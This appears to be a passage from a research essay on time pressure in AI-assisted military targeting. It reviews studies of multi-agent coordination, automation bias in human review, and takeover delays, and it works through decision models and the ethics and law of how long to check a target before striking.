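None of the scenarios is military, and the score counts every wrong second equally, whether or not anyone could get hurt. The formula still gives a rough idea of where a few seconds matter. For a 72-hour air plan, 2.35 seconds is negligible. It is about 2 percent of the two minutes an Exocet took to reach a ship like USS Stark. For a drone in a dogfight, it would be a serious problem, since it is nearly twice the longest control delay Thirtyacre tested.

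### Teams of AI agents

Several AI agents can divide up a task, but they may also have to wait for each other. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a video game. The agents had different tools and could see only part of the map. They had to build a shelter before a flood arrived, mine blocks before they vanished, or defeat a monster.

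The researchers ran each task both with the game paused while a model was processing and with the game still running. Each call to a model took about 20 seconds. Depending on the task, the agents had on average 25 to 44 seconds before they failed permanently, so a single call could use 45 to 79 percent of the available time.

| Task, with GPT-5.1 | One agent in charge: paused | One agent in charge: real time | Agents negotiate: paused | Agents negotiate: real time |
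|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 42% | 15% | 24% | 2% |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% | 5% | 54% | 0% |
| Defeat the monster | 28% | 6% | 40% | 3% |

The table shows how often the teams succeeded. When one agent was in charge, the others stood idle while it planned, and those that finished early had to wait for the rest. Agents that planned for themselves avoided this but spent more time negotiating. As these teams grew, the number of messages and model calls rose rapidly.

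Newer models may do better, since GPT-6 Astra typically answered in 2.35 seconds in Lin and Wang's test, although the tasks were different. The model's speed wasn't the only problem, because Yi and colleagues found that even with the game paused, the teams usually did worse than a simple program that knew the whole situation and followed hand-written rules.

Better coordination can remove some of the waiting. In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) had three agents review a software change under two arrangements. In the first, the agents worked one after another, and people passed messages between them. In the second, each agent announced its plan, a coordinating program flagged overlaps, and all three worked at the same time. The second arrangement cut the total time from 132 seconds to 27. Waiting and rework fell from 69 seconds to 3, while the models' combined processing time barely changed,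 from 63 seconds to 57.

This was a single run that introduced parallel work and announcements together, so it can't show how much the announcements helped. Three agents that share 57 seconds of thinking equally would need only 19 seconds if they worked in parallel, so much of the gain may have come from that alone. The announcements probably also helped by preventing the agents from doing conflicting work.

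Agents can also settle conflicts without discussion. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated four defenders protecting an area from two or four intruders for 40 seconds. In one version, a central commander gave all the orders. In another, each defender bid for the tasks it was best placed to do, and an automatic auction assigned them. In a third, the defenders used the same bids but chose tasks independently.

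Intruders got through in 15 percent of games against the auction team, 32 percent against the commander and 29 percent against the independent defenders. With perfect communications, the auction team never sent two defenders after the same task, while independent defenders did so in 68 percent of checks. When the researchers limited the radio's range, only 61 percent of the commander's orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The commander's failure rate rose by 18 percentage points, while the auction team's did not rise.

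The simulation paused while the models generated their answers, so these results compare only how well the teams coordinated. The pause hides a trade-off between the models' performance and their speed. When one defender reported false positions, intruders got past a commander using a cheaper model in 22 of 60 games, and past one using a stronger model in 4 of 60. The cheaper model typically took 2 seconds to answer and the stronger one 5.7. With the clock paused, a commander could issue new orders every second of game time, or 40 times in a game. In real time, a commander that waited for each answer before asking again could issue orders about 20 times with the cheaper model and 7 times with the stronger one.

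## Does a human check still catch errors when time is short?

A human check can catch errors even when time is short, but only if the reviewer has a way to tell when the machine is wrong. A reviewer who approves every recommendation adds delay without catching any errors. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are mistakes. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the mistakes lets 10 through. If the reviewer also rejects 10 percent of the 950 sound recommendations, strikes on 95 valid targets are lost or delayed, and some of those targets may be attackers firing on a platoon.

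### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. People sometimes follow wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they shot down the Tornado in 2003. They can also miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Some staff reportedly made that mistake before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to detect stale intelligence.

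Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's good advice in favor of one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its identification under extreme stress.

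A more reliable system can make the people who check it less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people followed more wrong advice from consistently accurate systems than from systems whose accuracy varied. The accurate system may still produce fewer errors overall, but the person checking it catches a smaller share of them.

### Cadets who could verify the answer

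Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

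In the easier rounds, people could check the AI's advice against a guide to the three features. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong in only about half of the trials. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, and the public had an 18.2 percent chance, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

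Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates the aversion to AI advice. It comes from 516 cadet trials, about as many as there would be if every easier round with AI advice were counted. In many of those rounds, the cadet's first answer must have already matched the AI's, so keeping it would not have meant rejecting the advice.

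The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but their training may not explain it. In practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right. The public got 52 percent, when guessing would have given 50, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, and cadets differ from other students in many ways. Every scored round had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much the limit mattered.

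### What a timer does

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a timer in an experiment with 316 paid online participants, who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw this advice along with the question, while others saw it only after giving their own answer. Half of the participants had a timer, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per question.

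| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per question, no timer | Seconds per question, timer | Flawed advice accepted, no timer | Flawed advice accepted, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

A second-best medicine earned half a point toward accuracy, and "flawed advice" includes both second-best and wrong recommendations.

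With the timer running, participants who saw the advice first accepted 59 percent of the flawed recommendations. Those who answered before seeing the advice accepted 44 percent but took 14 seconds longer per question. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The AI's advice was flawed on 40 percent of questions, so the 15-point difference in acceptance affected only about 6 percent of all answers, and not all of those changes were improvements.

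The extra 14 seconds may help more on hard questions. Among the participants who relied on the AI most, answering first raised accuracy on hard questions from 55 to 70 percent, but on easy questions it only slowed them down. These results come from an exploratory analysis of a smaller group, who saw a mixture of both arrangements.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 participants work in alternating five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After a timed block, participants kept hurrying in the untimed one. If officers do the same, they may keep rushing their checks after a busy period ends.

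### Later studies of time pressure

Swaroop and colleagues tested online workers on puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals on a task from their own field. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, when they could see an AI's estimate. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

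With the AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. But they did slightly worse at deciding whether a sample had reached 25 percent tumor cells, the level required for a certain DNA test. In 560 judgments, the experts replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer with its right one 29 times. Some of these changes might have happened without the AI, since people don't always give the same answer two weeks apart.

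The experts abandoned right answers 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. In general, the experts moved closer to the AI's estimates when time was short, though those with more experience relied on the AI less.

Other studies have conflicting findings on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite one that found more reliance under pressure and another that found less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people usually relied less on the AI's advice when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it.

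One explanation that would fit most of these results is that people in a hurry tend to keep whatever answer they already have. A machine's recommendation that arrives before they have made up their minds would then make automation bias more likely, and one that arrives afterwards would make them more likely to ignore good advice.

### Advice within two and a half seconds

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice that arrived at different speeds. Seventeen people in virtual reality watched a dark landscape from a simulated drone. They had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target, and a colored marker showed the AI's opinion. A fast AI responded instantly and was right 78 percent of the time, while a slow AI took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent.

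People were right 50 percent of the time when the fast AI was wrong and 61 percent of the time when the slow AI was wrong, perhaps because they had begun to form their own opinion before seeing the slow AI's. The slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from that of accuracy. But people usually trust an accurate adviser more, which would make them less likely to catch its errors, so it's more likely that the delay helped.

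These results suggest that the human check raised accuracy slightly with the fast AI and lowered it slightly with the slow AI. With the fast AI, people were right about 79 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the AI alone. They corrected half of its errors but were wrong in 13 percent of the cases where it was right, which added almost as many errors as they corrected. With the slow AI, people were right about 87 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the AI alone.

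Adding reviewers may not help if the same advice misleads all of them. Baker and colleagues combined the participants' answers to simulate teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, these teams were right 74 percent of the time with the fast AI and 100 percent with the slow one. The fast AI's instant advice led people to make the same mistakes, so their errors did not cancel out. The 100 percent figure is based on very few cases, since each person saw only about 15 wrong answers from the slow AI. The team members also never spoke to each other.

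### When the reviewer can't look again

More time doesn't help people check an AI's advice much if they can't look at the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each to mark enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile. They could take as long as they liked, but they couldn't see the symbol again.

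The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 percent in the second (423 people). Their initial answers had been right 72 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second, but when the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent. People who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with, so it was fairly sensible for them to defer to an adviser they believed to be competent.

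Real targeting staff would probably resist bad advice better than this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their usual work found much weaker bias or none. But experts can still be misled, as the pathologists' 38 mistakes show.

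An officer who sees only the machine's display is partly in the position of Holbrook's participants. The officer may notice that a target's coordinates lie in a lake, but can't discover from the display that the building has become a school. The same applies to an officer who has only a name and a rating from a system like Lavender, however long the review takes. (Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong.)

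### Advice on questions of judgment

Some military decisions have no answer that a reviewer can look up. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied how advice affects such decisions. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on simulated command tasks, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

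After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their choice, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of them returned to their original choice.

Choosing first did not stop the advice from influencing the cadets. The advice may have raised something they had overlooked, so its influence wasn't necessarily a failure. Very few said they were simply following their adviser, and some were openly skeptical. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The experiment measured influence rather than errors, and it had no group that chose again without advice. But if cadets can change their minds twice in one sitting, a commander's approval of a plan may depend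 partly on which recommendation came last.

### How long does it take to look up?

Even a reviewer with good information needs time to take it in. Researchers have measured a similar delay in self-driving cars that alert the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

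Drivers can take over from an automated car before they understand the situation. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle, though regaining control sometimes took as long as 21 seconds. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers in more urgent situations reacted faster but handled the car more roughly and less well, because they had too little time to take in the traffic around them.

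Drivers who have been doing something else are generally slower to take over from an automated car, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, was the best predictor of whether a driver would avoid a collision. An officer handling several urgent requests needs the same ability.

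Researchers still disagree about how much warning is enough. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* reports that earlier studies compared warnings of 5 to 8 seconds. Actual cars may give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two vehicles that warned the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane.

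These times are too short to serve as a standard for a command post. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windshield and usually has only to brake or steer. An officer may have to rebuild situation awareness from maps, reports and calls. In five seconds, an officer who has just turned away from another request could do little more than read the recommendation. An officer who has been following the fight closely would need less time.

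The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment are a closer comparison than the drivers. Their drones waited mostly because the operators hadn't noticed a problem. The driving studies leave out most of this delay, because an alert prompts the driver to look up.

### What a useful check includes

To catch errors, a reviewer needs evidence that the machine didn't supply or that they can verify separately. For a strike on a building, this might be a recent image or a call to someone who can see it. A second display of the same database entry would repeat any mistake in it. At Uruzgan, the commander had hours to decide but depended on a drone crew's mistaken account.

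The reviewer also needs enough time to use this evidence. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a pilot who supervises armed drones in combat might overlook a civilian aircraft in a rapidly produced list of targets. The article includes no measurements of this, but Baker's results make the worry credible. A reviewer who has two seconds per target may never open the information available, even if it is excellent. In that case, adding another source to the screen won't improve the check and could make it worse by giving the reviewer more to read.

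When there is time, reviewers probably benefit from recording their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. The evidence for this is moderate, and the benefit seems greatest on hard questions and for people who rely heavily on the software. Reviewers must then be willing to change their minds, or they will reject good advice. They also need the authority to stop a strike, so that they can act on their doubts.

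None of these experiments tested experienced officers in a working command post. The military participants were cadets, and most of the others were students or online workers. The machines were also wrong much more often than a force would presumably tolerate. Their error rates ranged from 10 percent in Baker's slow condition to about half at West Point. If errors were as rare as one in 500 recommendations, a reviewer might stop looking for them.

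The experiments also provide little evidence about problems the software fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these mistakes because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A reviewer at Minab would have had to question a target the system presented as ordinary.

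## How much delay is a further check worth?

A further check is worth the delay if it prevents more harm, on average, than people suffer while they wait for it. Suppose a wrong strike would kill *W* people, and a check that takes *d* minutes lowers the chance of a wrong strike by *q*. If the cost of delay is *r* lives a minute, the check is worthwhile when

*W* × *q* > *r* × *d*

If a wrong strike would kill ten people and a phone call lowers the chance of a wrong strike from 10 to 4 percent, the call saves 0.6 lives on average. That justifies a delay of up to 12 minutes if each minute of delay causes 0.05 deaths, but only 90 seconds if each minute causes 0.4. These numbers are invented, and a headquarters would find the real ones hard to estimate. The comparison also assumes that every life counts equally and that the force may lawfully strike, and a commander cannot take either assumption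 for granted.

### Information that can change a decision

Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a general version of this comparison for NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston, where flight engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens. If something seemed wrong while an engine was firing, the engineers had to decide quickly whether to let it continue. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. More sensor data might help them decide, but reading it took time.

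In this method, the value of an action depends on the true state of the world and on when someone acts. Horvitz and Barry write it as *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*), where *A* is the action, *H* is the state of the world and *t* is the delay. Since nobody knows *H* for certain, the expected value of an action is an average over the possible states, each weighted by its probability given the evidence *E*:

*EU*(*A*, *t*) = Σ *p*(*H* | *E*) × *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*)

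The best action is the one with the highest expected value. Now suppose a computer could show the engineer some further information, *e*, and that reading it would increase the delay from *t*(*E*) to *t*(*E* + *e*). If *A*₀ is the best action without the information and *A*₁ is the best action with it, the net value of showing it is

*EU*(*A*₁, *t*(*E* + *e*)) − *EU*(*A*₀, *t*(*E*))

The computer already has all the data, so it uses all of it to evaluate both actions. If the new information would not change the engineer's action, showing it takes time and has no benefit.

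A headquarters can make a similar comparison for information it doesn't have yet by averaging over the answers it might get. Suppose officers think there is a 90 percent chance that the figures on the slope in the valley are the enemy and a 10 percent chance that they are an allied patrol. Shelling the patrol would kill ten people, and leaving the enemy alone would lose three lives. Firing now would therefore lose one life on average and holding fire would lose 2.7, so the officers should fire if they can learn nothing more. But suppose they could find out for certain who is on the slope with a four-minute call. At 0.05 lives lost per minute of delay, the call would lose 0.2 lives and save one, for a net saving of 0.8 lives.

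A blurry drone picture might be worth nothing. Suppose it would either raise the chance that the figures are the enemy to 95 percent or lower it to 80. Even at 80 percent, firing would lead to 2 deaths on average and holding fire to 2.4, so the officers would fire whatever the picture showed. The picture is relevant, but it can't change the decision unless it could raise the chance that the figures are a patrol above 23 percent.

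Horvitz and Barry also considered users who don't react to information as an expert would, and for them replaced the best action with the probabilities of what the user would actually do. Trainers at NASA helped by removing the distinctions that trainees tend to miss from a model of an expert's knowledge. The same adjustment makes sense for military checks, because a hurried officer may see a recent photograph of a school and still approve the target.

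An earlier version of the NASA software went into service in 1993, and a prototype of the next version used the new method to highlight important data in color. Experts and trainees liked it, but Horvitz and Barry don't report whether it improved their decisions.

The method also needs a good model of the situation. NASA knew how its engines worked and could ask an expert how quickly a fault would become dangerous. Headquarters staff know far less about their enemy. If their software relies on a wrong record, it may assign such a high probability to a target being valid that it calculates almost no value for another check.

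### How long to keep checking

A staff that keeps looking for mistakes usually finds the obvious ones first, so each further minute tends to help less than the one before. A simple model of this is

*p*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × e^(−*kt*)

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that the decision is wrong after *t* minutes of checking. The chance of an error that no amount of checking will reveal is *a*, the chance of one that checking can reveal is *b*, and *k* is the rate at which the staff find such errors. If a wrong decision costs *W* lives and each minute of delay costs *r*, the expected loss is

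*L*(*t*) = *W* × *p*(*t*) + *r* × *t*

Waiting slightly longer adds to the loss from delay at a rate of *r* lives a minute. It also reduces the expected loss from errors, at a rate of *Wkb* × e^(−*kt*). The staff should stop checking when these two rates are equal, which gives a best waiting time of

*t*\* = ln(*Wkb* / *r*) / *k*

If *Wkb* is no greater than *r*, then from the start waiting does at least as much harm as it prevents, so the best waiting time is zero.

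Suppose *W* is 10, *a* is 0.02, *b* is 0.08 and *k* is 0.5 per minute. The decision then starts with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and checking can lower this to 2 percent at best.

| Lives lost per minute of delay | Best wait | Expected loss with the best wait | Expected loss if the force acts at once | Expected loss after a ten-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.8 minutes | 0.25 lives | 1.00 | 0.26 |
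| 0.05 | 4.2 minutes | 0.51 lives | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 or more | None | 1.00 lives | 1.00 | 4.21 or more |

If delay causes 0.05 expected deaths a minute, the exact stopping time matters little. Compared with stopping at 4.2 minutes, stopping at three raises total expected deaths by only 0.02, and stopping at six raises them by 0.03. But if the force waits more than about 16 minutes, the total is higher than if it had acted at once.

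If a wrong strike would kill 20 people instead of 10, the best wait is only 1.4 minutes longer. Making the checks twice as fast reduces the best wait from 4.2 minutes to 2.8 and the expected loss from 0.51 to 0.39 lives. But if the staff take an average of 20 minutes to find a mistake, *k* falls to 0.05 and checking is no longer worth any delay.

The model assumes that somebody will act eventually and calculates only when, so a best wait of zero doesn't mean that the force should strike. If holding fire altogether had an expected loss of 0.3 lives, it would be better than a strike with an expected loss of 0.51. The troops may also be able to withdraw or go around the building the fire is coming from.

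### What breaks the model

The calculated best wait can be longer than a fixed deadline allows. The headquarters in the valley had eight minutes to decide, so if it waited the calculated 8.8 minutes, the artillery would come too late to help.

A target that may leave at any moment also shortens the best wait. Suppose an enemy rocket crew will kill two people if it escapes, and such crews stay for ten minutes on average. If these deaths add to the other losses, and waiting otherwise causes 0.05 deaths a minute on average, the best wait falls from 4.2 minutes to about 1.1.

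When nobody knows the deadline, it may be wise to decide before the most likely one. Kao, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence*, used simple models to study how groups of animals decide when to act, such as when to begin a migration. As the simulated animals gathered information, their timing first improved and then worsened, because the best moment had passed before they decided. When the best moment varied around an average of 21 time steps, the groups did best by deciding before step 21, because waiting too long increased their error faster than extra information had reduced it.

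Kao and colleagues also point out that being late often does more harm than being early. An animal that leaves a tidal estuary early misses some food, while one that leaves late may be stranded and die. In war, acting early can be the worse mistake if a force strikes a family as a result, so it can't adopt "when in doubt, go early" as a general rule.

A bigger problem is that the headquarters may not know the rates. The evacuation studies covered only people who were already wounded, and the experiments on human review didn't measure how quickly a working command post finds errors.

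Underestimating the danger to the troops can lose more lives than overestimating it. Suppose a headquarters thinks each minute of waiting loses 0.005 lives, so it waits 8.8 minutes, but the true rate is 0.4. It loses 2.7 more lives on average than if it had acted at once. If it instead acts at once when waiting would lose only 0.005 lives a minute, it loses about 0.75 more lives than it needed to. A headquarters that considers both rates equally likely should use their average, which gives a best wait of 1.4 minutes. It might do better to spend 20 seconds asking the troops how bad the situation is. At Ganjgal, Swenson thought the operations center never understood how urgent his requests were.

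An officer may feel more certain after ten minutes of checking find nothing, but that result means little if the check could not have found the mistake. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff's imagery is too old to show the errors a check would normally reveal. Even a very long check then leaves a 6 percent chance of error instead of 2 percent. If delay loses 0.05 lives a minute, the best wait also falls from 4.2 minutes to 2.8, because the check is useless half of the time. McLaughlin's team was in this position when it checked the mosque.

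Finally, an enemy can exploit a predictable wait. A rocket crew that knows a headquarters always checks for four minutes will try to leave within three. If the check takes longer near houses, the crew has a reason to set up beside one. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual once gave a similar warning that presuming people are civilians might encourage defenders to mix with civilians, putting more civilians at risk.

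The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a force should check less. An enemy can also benefit from hasty strikes. Condra and colleagues found that attacks increased in Afghan districts after international forces harmed civilians. The harm from delay and from error both depend partly on how the enemy responds, but the formula treats them as fixed.

### Whose lives count, and how much?

So far, the model has given every death the same weight. Suppose the ten people on the slope are civilians, while soldiers are the ones who die during the delay. If a force gives each civilian's life a weight of *w* compared with a soldier's, the best waiting time becomes

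*t*\* = ln(*wWkb* / *r*) / *k*

If each minute of delay leads to 0.05 soldiers' deaths on average, giving civilian and soldier deaths equal weight results in the usual wait of 4.2 minutes. Counting a civilian as half a soldier shortens the wait to 2.8 minutes, and counting a civilian as an eighth of a soldier eliminates it.

In 2005, Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general who later headed military intelligence, proposed an order of priority for protecting soldiers and civilians. As Luban (2011) summarizes it in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, a military should put the safety of its own country's civilians, and of civilians in territory it effectively controls, above that of its soldiers, but put its soldiers' safety above that of civilians elsewhere. Kasher and Yadlin reason that a soldier is also a citizen, and in Israel often a conscript, so the state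 needs a good justification for risking the soldier's life.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take the same care regardless of the civilians' nationality. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) quotes their guideline that armies should fight "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants".

Margalit and Walzer defended their position with a series of imaginary cases. In each, the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah captures an Israeli kibbutz, and soldiers have to retake it without killing the civilians inside. In the first, the civilians are Israelis. In the next two, they are American Jews, first supporters of Israel and then protesters against its policies. In the last, they are villagers whom Hezbollah has brought from Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer argue that the soldiers should accept the same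 risks every time, because only the civilians' nationality and opinions change.

In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin objected that a kibbutz in Israel is under Israel's effective control, so their own principles would protect everyone there. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army doesn't control a place it has to fight its way into. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer won this point, and he seems right.

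The two sides also disagreed about warnings. Kasher and Yadlin accepted that an army must make some sacrifices to protect civilians, but said it need not endanger its soldiers. They pointed to the more than 150,000 warning phone calls made to people during Israel's 2008–2009 operation in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people never leave, perhaps because they are old or sick or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out whether the civilians have left, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

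A check can endanger both the soldiers who wait for its result and those who go to look. A drone can't see into a basement, but where it can see what the army needs to know, it may remove the danger to those who go to look.

The dispute concerns only the minimum care that soldiers owe to any civilian whom their own attack endangers. In reply to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, Margalit and Walzer denied that a state owes foreigners everything it owes its own citizens, such as health care or police protection. Luban adds that soldiers may choose to take extra risks for their own people.

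### Can an army order its soldiers to take "some risk"?

Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, accept the risks to soldiers that a mission requires, and reject the charge that they want soldiers to take none. But they consider it excessive to add more risk just to protect civilians in territory the state doesn't control. They also think an order to accept "some risk" is too vague, because every commander would interpret it differently.

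Kasher and Yadlin prefer methods that protect civilians without adding to the soldiers' danger. If a terrorist is hiding in a building with civilians, for example, they would use an armored tractor to start collapsing the walls, so that the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders, rather than bomb the building or send in infantry. They also approve of sometimes postponing a strike, as the Israeli chief of staff Moshe Ya'alon once did when the target was Salah Shehadeh. But they warn commanders not to assume that another opportunity will come unless intelligence supports that assumption.

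In one of Kasher and Yadlin's examples, terrorists in a building in Gaza are about to fire a missile at the Israeli town of Sderot. An infantry company probably couldn't arrive before the launch. The missile might kill 20 citizens, and ten soldiers might die in the fighting, while an immediate strike would endanger a few neighbors. The example is a good argument against sending the infantry but a poor test of the disagreement, because Margalit and Walzer need not favor risking soldiers' lives when that wouldn't stop the missile. They disagree with Kasher and Yadlin about cases where soldiers could take a closer look and still succeed.

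Walzer (2016) argues in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin* that the two have already accepted some extra risk to soldiers, because they agree that an attack must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. That rule will sometimes forbid the attack that is safest for the soldiers and leave only a more dangerous one. Kasher and Yadlin could reply that the army may cancel the mission instead. But if the mission has to go ahead, Walzer is right that somebody must take the extra risk.

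Walzer admits that "some risk" is not a precise answer for officers, and says philosophers in their offices shouldn't try to provide one. McMahan, another philosopher, notes that supporters of the traditional view of just war agree that soldiers must accept greater risk up to a point, but disagree about where that point is.

Luban offers a more definite limit. When soldiers choose a tactic that is safer for themselves, Luban argues, the risk it adds for civilians should never exceed the risk it removes for the soldiers, since soldiers' lives are worth no more than civilians'. Luban calls the ratio of the added risk to the removed risk the risk transfer ratio.

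The waiting model can express the same limit. At 0.05 soldiers' lives a minute, striking just before the best moment of 4.2 minutes shifts risk at about one to one, while striking just after the checking begins shifts it at eight to one. So in this example, Luban's limit sets a minimum wait of 4.2 minutes if the soldiers strike at all. Luban doubts that anyone can usually calculate such ratios in battle and offers them mainly as a way to think about the choice.

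Luban applies the idea to Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first, in case there were civilians inside. Luban assumes, for illustration, that the warning saves any civilians but gives Richards a 50 percent chance of injury if there are Germans. If a cellar holds either Germans or one civilian, the warning prevents more casualties than it causes, on average, when the chance of a civilian is above one third. If the cellar holds either Germans or a family of three civilians, the threshold falls to one seventh.

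Some people argue that a soldier's life should count for more because the army needs soldiers to win. Luban replies that this counts the soldier twice, once as a person and once as a military asset, while counting the civilian only once. An army that values soldiers as assets can also order them into danger when this helps the mission. Luban says the duty to protect fellow citizens means protecting them from the enemy. The duty not to kill innocent people through one's own violence is owed to everyone.

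Luban also asked several military ethicists at West Point about relying on heavy firepower to keep soldiers safe. All of them thought soldiers should accept some risk to spare civilians. One major who had fought in Iraq wrote of the soldier, "I insist that he must not treat his own life as more valuable." Luban acknowledges that a few officers who teach ethics may not represent the army as a whole.

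Even with equal weights, the model may produce too short a wait, because it gives *W* the same value however uncertain the force was. Lazar (2015) argues in the journal *Ethics* that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it seemed, at the time, that the person was innocent. A hundred strikes that each have a 2 percent chance of error and 20 strikes that each have a 10 percent chance both hit two wrong targets on average. If Lazar is right, the wrongful deaths in the second group are morally worse.

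Weighing soldiers and foreign civilians equally is easier to defend than Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, which always puts soldiers first. Their ranking would allow soldiers to avoid a tiny risk by imposing a large one on a family. But equal weights don't determine how much risk soldiers must accept to save a smaller number of civilians, so people who reject the ranking can still disagree about that.

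### What the law does not leave to the calculation

The main legal rules on checking a target are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Quéguiner (2006) explains them in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid harming civilians as far as feasible, and warn civilians of attacks that may affect them unless circumstances prevent it.

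The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if commanders expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Luban writes that its proportionality rule has become customary law, which also applies to countries outside the treaty.

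These rules require care, not perfect results. A force doesn't have to own the most advanced sensors, but it must use the best means reasonably available to it. If the target is in doubt, it must get more information before attacking. Quéguiner also cites the view that a force must update its information if time has passed since it planned the attack. A long approval process may therefore make another check necessary.

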